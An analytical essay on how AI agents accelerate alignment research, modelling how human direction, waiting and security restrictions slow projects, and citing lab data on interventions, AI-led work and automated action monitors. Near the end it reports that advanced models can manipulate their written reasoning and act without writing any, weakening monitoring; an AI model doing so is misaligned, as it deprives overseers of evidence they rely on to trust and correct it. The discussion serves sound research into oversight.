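Faster programming could still help conceptual work indirectly, by giving researchers more time to think and by exposing bad ideas sooner. Suppose a team needs two weeks to think of an explanation and eight weeks to test it, and one explanation in five passes. On average, the team needs five attempts, or 50 weeks, to find a good one. If agents cut the test to one week, five attempts take 15 weeks, and the team finds good explanations 3.3 times as fast without thinking any faster. The gain disappears if no experiment can distinguish a good explanation from a bad one.

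In *Video and transcript of talk on automating alignment*, Carlsmith hopes for a "one-two punch" in which AI first takes over alignment research that experiments or proofs can check, and that research then helps to automate the rest. For example, researchers could plant mistakes in philosophical arguments, find people who miss them, and test whether AI assistance helps those people spot them. They could keep recent results in string theory out of a model's training data and see whether physicists from other fields can use the model to reproduce them. To practice forecasting, they could build a simple simulated civilization, predict what will happen in it and then run it forward.

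In his notes, Carlsmith says that the proposal to have AI systems debate each other in front of a human judge would have counted as empirical research if researchers had been able to test it immediately. Quick, easy experiments would probably help most with ideas like this one, which already suggest a test. These are arguments about what could happen, and Carlsmith doesn't measure how much conceptual research has gained.

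The opposing case is that faster experiments draw effort toward whatever is easy to test. Mathematicians have a similar worry. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026), written by a group of mathematicians and endorsed by the International Mathematical Union, calls for action on the challenges that AI poses for mathematics research. A commentary on it, *Mathematics not facts not values*, describes the danger that mathematicians will prioritize questions because they suit AI systems and not because they deepen understanding. Alignment researchers have a similar incentive, since a team can now finish more empirical projects in the time that one conceptual project takes.

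Faster experiments could give researchers more time to think, but they could also remove some of the experience that good questions come from. The Fields medalists argue that years of training have developed the ability to ask new questions as well as to answer them. Gowers found his pattern because he was working out the differences himself. A safety researcher who reads a few hundred model responses may notice that some of the apparent lies are misunderstandings, while one who reads an agent's summary may see only the score.

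Which effect is larger depends on what researchers do with the time they save. A researcher who used to spend 20 of every 100 hours on conceptual questions might save 40 hours on coding. If 10 of those hours go to conceptual questions, the time spent on them rises by half. If all 40 go to more experiments, and interpreting the extra results takes 10 hours away from conceptual questions, that time falls by half. Companies could find out which is happening by recording how researchers divide their time, as Chan and colleagues recommend.

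### A study that would measure conceptual work

A direct study could use questions that are conceptual now but that planned experiments will partly settle. One example is whether a goal belongs to the model or to the character it plays, since the two answers predict different behavior when the model leaves its role.

Forty researchers would each work on two such questions, spending six weeks on each. A coin flip would decide which question they could use AI on for ideas, arguments and criticism. On both questions, agents would write code and run small experiments from the researcher's written description, as in TasteVal. The same forty people would serve as the comparison group when working without AI's help in thinking. METR's second trial lost the work on which AI helps most. To avoid this, the organizers would assign the questions themselves and count any abandoned question as no progress.

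Every two weeks, each researcher would hand in a memo. Separate readers, who don't know whether AI helped, would estimate the probability of each result in 20 experiments that nobody has run yet. They would then read one memo and estimate again. The writer of the memo would not see the list of experiments, so the memo could help only by giving readers an understanding that they can apply to new cases. Once the organizers have run the experiments, the outcome is the fall in the readers' average squared error:

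progress = average of (p_before − r)² − average of (p_after − r)²

Here p is the reader's probability for a result, and r is 1 if the result occurs and 0 if it doesn't. A reader who starts at 50 percent on every experiment has an average error of 0.25. If the memo moves the reader to 70 percent for the results that occur and 30 percent for those that don't, the error falls to 0.09 and the memo scores 0.16. A memo that misleads its readers gets a negative score, even if it is well written.

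Readers might improve their estimates on a second attempt even without a memo, so some would get a summary of the existing literature instead. The organizers would subtract this group's improvement from every memo's score. If the memos written without AI then reach an average score of 0.10 after six weeks, and those written with AI reach it after three or less, the speedup is at least 2. Forty researchers would be enough to detect a difference of about half a standard deviation. Their part alone would take 480 person-weeks, or roughly ten years of one person's time.

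Carlsmith's planted mistakes would provide a second outcome. The organizers would insert a false assumption into half of a set of arguments, and each researcher would review some of the arguments with AI and some without. The organizers could then count the planted mistakes that researchers miss, which they can't do with ordinary papers because they don't know where the mistakes are. They would also count the sound arguments that researchers reject, since a reviewer who objects to everything would find every mistake.

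The main weakness is the choice of questions. A question that an experiment will settle within a year or so borders on empirical research, and the result might not hold for questions such as whether a plan for controlling much more capable models is sound. For those questions, planted mistakes may be the best quick test, but they show only how well people find faults in an argument that someone else has written.

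## What human direction slows

When people direct AI agents, the agents sometimes have to wait for them. A lab could remove some of this waiting without losing anything, but during the rest, people are doing part of the research.

### Five ways people take time

Human direction adds time when people set the goal, steer an agent during a task, leave finished work waiting, review output or approve the next step. Most of these can either delay engineering or be conceptual work, which is thinking that could change the question, the measure or the explanation. The examples below come from a project like the one on honesty.

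| How people take time | When it only delays engineering | When it is conceptual work |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the goal | Writing out instructions that everyone already agrees on | Defining deception |
| Steering mid-task | Telling an agent that it loaded the wrong model | Deciding whether a refusal to answer counts as honest |
| Leaving finished work waiting | A run ends at 6 p.m. and nobody looks at it until 9 a.m. | – |
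| Reviewing output | Checking the code for bugs | Working out whether a higher score means more honesty |
| Approving the next step | Agreeing to repeat a run | Choosing between a larger model and a better benchmark |

Setting a goal can take seconds when everyone knows what success looks like. Anthropic describes a routine upgrade that began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the computing cluster and little more than some text about the problem. In about two hours, Claude traced the crashes to one obscure setting and confirmed a fix, work that would normally have taken two to three days. The goal was obvious because success meant that the jobs stopped crashing. A team that wants a more honest model has no such obvious test of success, and a faster agent won't shorten the days the team spends looking for one.

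Better agents will also remove only some of the need for human direction. They may need fewer corrections for their own mistakes, but sometimes a person sees the first results and realizes that they asked for the wrong thing. That person would have to change course even if the agent had followed its instructions perfectly.

Companies have complained most about delays in review. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Anthropic regards its code review as a textbook example of Amdahl's law. An automated Claude reviewer now reads every proposed change before it can merge. Anthropic tested the tool on old code and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. Those bugs had all reached users despite the checks in place at the time, so the tool is a useful addition. But the test doesn't show how often the tool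 would miss bugs that human reviewers catch, and Anthropic would need to know that before it could drop human review.

### A model of deciding and waiting

Suppose a project consists of n rounds. In each round, agents work for a hours, the result waits w hours until a person looks at it, and the person spends h hours deciding what to do next. The project takes

time with people = n(a + h + w)

Without people, an AI system makes the decisions as well. If its choices are worse, the project will need more rounds, say k times as many, so it takes

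time without people = k·n·a

(The AI's own deciding time is part of a.) Removing people therefore saves time only if

k < (a + h + w) / a

Take a project of 20 rounds, each with two hours of agent work, half an hour of deciding and six hours of waiting.

| Arrangement | Rounds | Hours per round | Total hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| People decide, after a wait | 20 | 8.5 | 170 |
| People decide at once | 20 | 2.5 | 50 |
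| AI decides as well as people (k = 1) | 20 | 2 | 40 |
| AI needs half as many rounds again (k = 1.5) | 30 | 2 | 60 |

Waiting for replies takes 120 of the project's 170 hours, and deciding takes 10. With these waits, removing people saves time as long as the AI needs fewer than 4.25 times as many rounds (8.5/2). If people answer at once, the limit falls to 1.25 times, so an AI that needs 1.5 times as many rounds makes the project slower. A lab that compares its agents with people who reply slowly could blame human judgment for a delay that comes mostly from waiting.

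A lab can also have people make fewer of the decisions. If a person chooses the next step only after every fifth round and the AI chooses the rest of the time, the 20-round project has four delays of 6.5 hours and takes 66 hours. Even if the AI's choices raise the number of rounds to 30, the project takes 99 hours. A bad choice by the AI would waste at most five rounds before a person had a chance to notice it.

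When agents work faster, human decisions take up a larger share of each round. If agents need only 0.2 hours a round and people still answer at once, a round takes 0.7 hours, and the person's share rises from 20 to 71 percent. The threshold is now 3.5. An AI that needs twice as many rounds as a person would have finished later at the old speed, but now finishes much sooner, although its judgment is no better. It also runs twice as many experiments, so a lab short of computing power may still prefer the person.

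Agent time can't always fall that far, because it includes running the experiments. In the honesty project, a training run took about half an hour however quickly the agent wrote the program. If each experiment ran for a week, human direction, with half an hour of deciding and six hours of waiting, would add less than 4 percent to that time, and the threshold would be 1.04. One badly chosen experiment would waste the whole week. Chen and colleagues expect some of the harder alignment failures to need slow experiments, so this case may become common in safety research.

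The model assumes that a project without people reaches the same result as one with them, but after more rounds. On problems with a clear score, k may already be below 1 for the best AI models, since they needed less computing time than experts on TasteVal. But an AI that never questions a bad measure won't reach the right answer, however many rounds it runs. The team that mistook accuracy for honesty would have had this problem if it had handed every decision to an AI that shared its mistake.

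The formula gives an absurd answer for conceptual research. Suppose an agent writes a batch of possible definitions of a goal in six minutes and a researcher spends 16 hours thinking about them. The threshold is 16.1/0.1, or 161, so removing the researcher would appear to save time even if the AI needed 160 times as many rounds. But those 16 hours are most of the research, because someone has to think about the definitions to know whether any of them is good.

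### Directing several projects at once

A researcher who directs one project and responds immediately is busy for half an hour out of every 2.5 hours. The other two hours are enough to direct four more projects. All five then finish in 50 hours, or one for every 10 hours of the researcher's time.

With 17 projects, the researcher needs 8.5 hours to attend to them all, so each result waits six hours and every project takes 170 hours. The researcher still completes an average of one project per 10 hours. The long wait in the original example could therefore come from having 17 projects to direct rather than from being slow to answer. Directing several projects recovers the output that one project loses to waiting, but each project takes as long as before, and any project beyond the fifth only lengthens the queue.

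Once the researcher is fully occupied, faster agents don't raise output either, because each project still needs 20 half-hour decisions. With agents ten times as fast, the researcher could stay just as busy with only two projects and finish both in 20 hours. Finishing sooner matters when one project depends on the result of another, or when a company needs a safety result before it releases a model.

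The calculation assumes that switching between projects takes no time. If remembering each project's status adds 15 minutes to every decision, output falls by a third. One Anthropic employee described days when everything breaks for no apparent reason and they realize they no longer know what they have been doing.

Anthropic's own research suggests that many of its staff are near this limit. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026, interactive agents there worked six times as many hours as employees. It concludes that human attention has become the bottleneck for what agents produce. Even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents write. Employees have responded with what the paper calls "meta-work", such as building tools that show what the agents are doing. Meta-work can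 shorten each decision, but it also takes time, and a summary may leave out the odd response that would have made someone question the measure.

People at OpenAI differ widely in how much agent work they take on. By mid-August, the median member of the research organization used more than $600 of AI computing a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, while the top tenth each used more than $7,000. Kahn (2026) infers in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that a few people are comfortable with many agents and most use them more hesitantly. But spending doesn't measure output, and the heaviest users may also have the longest queues of unread results.

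### How often people step in

OpenAI found that people intervened at least once in over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the six months before its September report. The hours are OpenAI's estimates of how long a person would need. Kahn describes them as the time agents took, but the agents may have finished much sooner.

If half of such tasks succeed without help, and the tasks are independent, a project made up of ten of them has about a one in a thousand chance of finishing without anyone stepping in. People therefore can't leave most projects of this length alone. That may change, since OpenAI found that its agents' success rates generally rose between January and July.

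The rate at which people intervene doesn't measure how much they delay the work. Suppose people step in on 55 of 100 tasks and spend five minutes each time. If they answer at once, the interventions take less than five hours. If every agent has to wait 14 hours overnight for its answer, the waiting adds up to 770 hours. OpenAI's figure is consistent with both. It also counts people who corrected a mistake together with people who changed their minds about what they wanted, although only the corrections would show that agents need to improve.

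Anthropic reports that its staff have corrected, redirected or taken over from Claude less and less often over the past year. On its most open-ended tasks, Claude's success rate reached 76 percent in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. Another Claude judged these sessions and counted one as successful only if the agent clearly succeeded without corrections. These figures aren't comparable with OpenAI's, because OpenAI also counts tasks as successful when a person helped, and the tasks differ. Anthropic's trend suggests that steering takes less of people's time per task than it used to. Neither company's figures are much evidence about goals, because in every session a person had already decided what to ask for.

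### How much of the work AI leads

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* measures how much of the company's AI research and development is done by AI. Its index uses Epoch AI's scale from 0 to 5, on which people still direct the work closely at level 3 but only supervise it at level 4.

Anthropic had its own models judge which level each kind of work had reached, using Slack messages and other internal records. In August 2026, Claude led 26 percent of the work (level 4). Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* gives the February figure as less than 1 percent. More than 90 percent of the work was at level 3 or above, so at least 64 percent was at level 3. None was at level 5, at which an AI would find a problem, decide how to address it, and build, test and deploy a solution without human involvement. Soni's *Anthropic says Claude now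 leads a quarter of work* also reports that Claude was not fully autonomous in any area measured.

The method has obvious weaknesses. Written records show more clearly who did the work than who had the idea. If two researchers choose a direction over lunch and one of them asks Claude to pursue it, the record may consist almost entirely of Claude's work. Claude models also judged how much Claude had contributed, and Anthropic calls the index a prototype. The rise from under 1 percent to 26 percent in six months is too large to dismiss as noise, but it could partly reflect people keeping better records of the work they give to agents.

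Even a perfect index wouldn't measure delay. Two tasks can both be at level 4 when one supervisor approves the result within minutes and the other takes a week. The 26 percent also can't be used as a share of time in Amdahl's law, because people still spend time supervising AI-led work, and the remaining 74 percent includes a lot of work that agents do.

The pace of research at Anthropic has roughly doubled with humans still directing the work. According to The Indian Express, METR found that human researchers remain in control there and that much of the acceleration comes from using AI as a research assistant. METR also saw some signs that fully autonomous contributions will soon play a larger role. Outsiders can't tell whether the pace would have increased more without human direction, or less because of worse decisions.

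### Whether human choice of direction caps progress

Anthropic argues that progress would keep compounding even if Claude never developed good research taste. By its account, setting direction is a single-digit percentage of the work, so people who hand over the rest can each direct far more. If setting direction took a fraction d of their time before, they can now direct up to 1/d times as much work, which is about 11 times as much if d is 9 percent and 100 times as much if d is 1 percent.

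In one of the futures Anthropic describes, people still set research directions and judge results while a company of 100 does the work of 10,000 or even 100,000. The human share of the work would have to be 1 percent to match 10,000 people and 0.1 percent to match 100,000, which is well below the single-digit share Anthropic describes today. The forecast therefore assumes that the human share will keep shrinking.

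The main issue is whether it does, because an increase of 1/d is a one-time gain, however large. In the 20-round project, human decisions would still take 10 hours even if the agents worked instantly. Better AI could reduce those hours only by needing fewer decisions or by making each one quicker, for example by presenting the evidence more clearly. The falling rate of corrections at Anthropic is evidence that agents need fewer decisions once they have a goal. A company can also hire more people to choose goals, and Wilmers and colleagues found that Anthropic's hiring managers increasingly emphasize autonomy and judgment over technical expertise.

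Anthropic itself raises the objection that choosing what to work on matters most, however little time it takes. It says that without that judgment, Claude would be a capable assistant but couldn't drive AI progress on its own, and that it is unclear whether current training methods can produce it.

A researcher who takes 10 days to choose a direction and 100 days to pursue it finishes two projects in 220 working days. If agents take over the 100 days, the researcher can choose 22 directions in the same time, still spending 10 days on each choice. But they presumably started with their two best ideas, so the other 20 may be worth less. Some of those choices may also depend on results that aren't available yet. In the online discussion of Kwa's note on Anthropic's code, one participant described testing product ideas much faster than before but finding good ones about as often, so the speed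 of testing was not what limited a team like that.

Anthropic replies that paradigm-shifting ideas in AI arrive years apart, and that most progress in between is incremental. The past year fits this reply but doesn't confirm it. In the statement that ETV Bharat reproduces, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish says METR concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. If people made those contributions, much of the progress may have come from them or from the agents' thousands of smaller improvements. A clearer test would be whether the pace keeps rising while people make the same number of decisions as before.

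Safety research probably reaches the cap sooner. Anthropic's single-digit share covers only the choice of direction, and people still do much of the interpretation in safety research too. A researcher who does only the choosing and interpreting can finish about 2.7 times as many projects like the 100-day empirical one. In the conceptual project, thinking takes 80 of the 100 days, so the same division of work allows only 1.25 times as many. Anthropic's argument is therefore fairly convincing for work on making models more capable, where the measure of success is mostly settled, but it supports a much smaller speedup for conceptual alignment research unless AI also becomes good at the thinking.

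### Security restrictions are a separate delay

People also slow research by restricting where agents may run and what they may use. A restriction can delay a project for weeks even when everyone agrees on the next experiment, so attributing that delay to human direction would overstate how much human judgment slows research.

OpenAI imposed two restrictions of this kind in the summer of 2026. After the security incident in July, it restored its training service only under much tighter rules, and the computing power used for reinforcement learning fell sharply while teams adapted. Some work continued despite the two-week pause, and Astra-class experiments used most of their computing power between July 20 and August 6 to test safety and security improvements.

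The August restriction moved work on Astra into more secure environments, because early evidence suggested that the model might have critical cyber capabilities. The 59.2 percent fall in Astra-class reinforcement learning that followed came with a 17.2 percent rise for other models, which made up for about 85 percent of it. Those figures imply how large each part was. If A is the Astra-class allocation before August 7 and O is the allocation to other models, then

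0.172 × O ≈ 0.85 × 0.592 × A

so O was about 2.9 times A. Astra-class work had used roughly a quarter of the total, and the total fell by only about 2 percent.

The restriction therefore delayed work on one class of model but hardly reduced the total amount of computing. OpenAI says this is consistent with researchers moving some of their training and experiments to other models. Steady computing use doesn't show that research continued at the same speed, because researchers may learn less from experiments on an older model, and some questions about Astra can be answered only on Astra. A safety team that wanted to know why Astra misbehaved, for example, might have lost a week.

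Security checks don't have to wait for people. In August, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. A monitoring program screened every action before the agent could carry it out, usually within seconds. Mint reports that the program screened more than a billion decisions that month and blocked one in 47,000, or at least 21,000. At ten seconds per decision, human review would have required more than 17,000 full-time reviewers. A second system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of the most serious reach a person.

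These monitors screen for dangerous actions, not poor research decisions. An agent that spends a week carefully measuring the wrong thing would pass every check. Automating security approval therefore removes one cause of waiting, but someone still has to direct the research.

Restrictions may still become a bigger limit than direction. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, expects general AI progress to depend increasingly on how far developers trust their monitoring, according to Kahn. One of the main monitoring methods is to read the steps a model writes as it reasons, which Pachocki says is becoming less reliable. Advanced models can manipulate those steps, and can sometimes complete complex tasks without writing any. If reviewers have less evidence, they will take longer over each decision or make it with less confidence. In that case, faster safety research would also speed up general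 AI progress, because it would supply the evidence that developers are waiting for.

### What human direction costs safety research

No published study estimates how much human direction slows safety research. OpenAI's intervention rate and Anthropic's index both cover AI research in general, and neither measures how long agents wait. METR may have seen better evidence at Anthropic, but Mowshowitz notes that the company's redactions covered the analysis of possible bottlenecks. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, finds the existing evidence insufficient for measuring the automation of AI research at all. It says the public depends almost entirely on patchy information that companies choose to release.

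The closest figures for safety are shares of computing power. In a sample week in July, safety work used 6 percent of Anthropic's research computing and about 12 percent of the computing for research that AI itself carried out. Soni adds that Anthropic counted work as capability work if it advanced safety and capability equally, so both shares may be too low.

The higher share might suggest that Anthropic's safety researchers delegate work to agents at least as readily as their colleagues do. It might also only mean that safety projects need fewer large training runs, so agents account for more of their computing. In either case, the share doesn't measure how long a safety researcher takes to read a result, or how much reading it improves the next experiment.

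Anthropic could estimate how long agents wait for people from records like those it already uses for the index. For each task, it would need to know when the agent finished, when someone opened the result and when they replied. Comparing the reply with the agent's proposed next step would show how often people changed the plan. To test whether those changes were worth the wait, a lab could let agents carry out their proposals in a random half of the cases where a mistake would be harmless, then compare how many rounds the two sets of projects needed. For conceptual research, people would also need to judge whether both sets had reached equally good answers.
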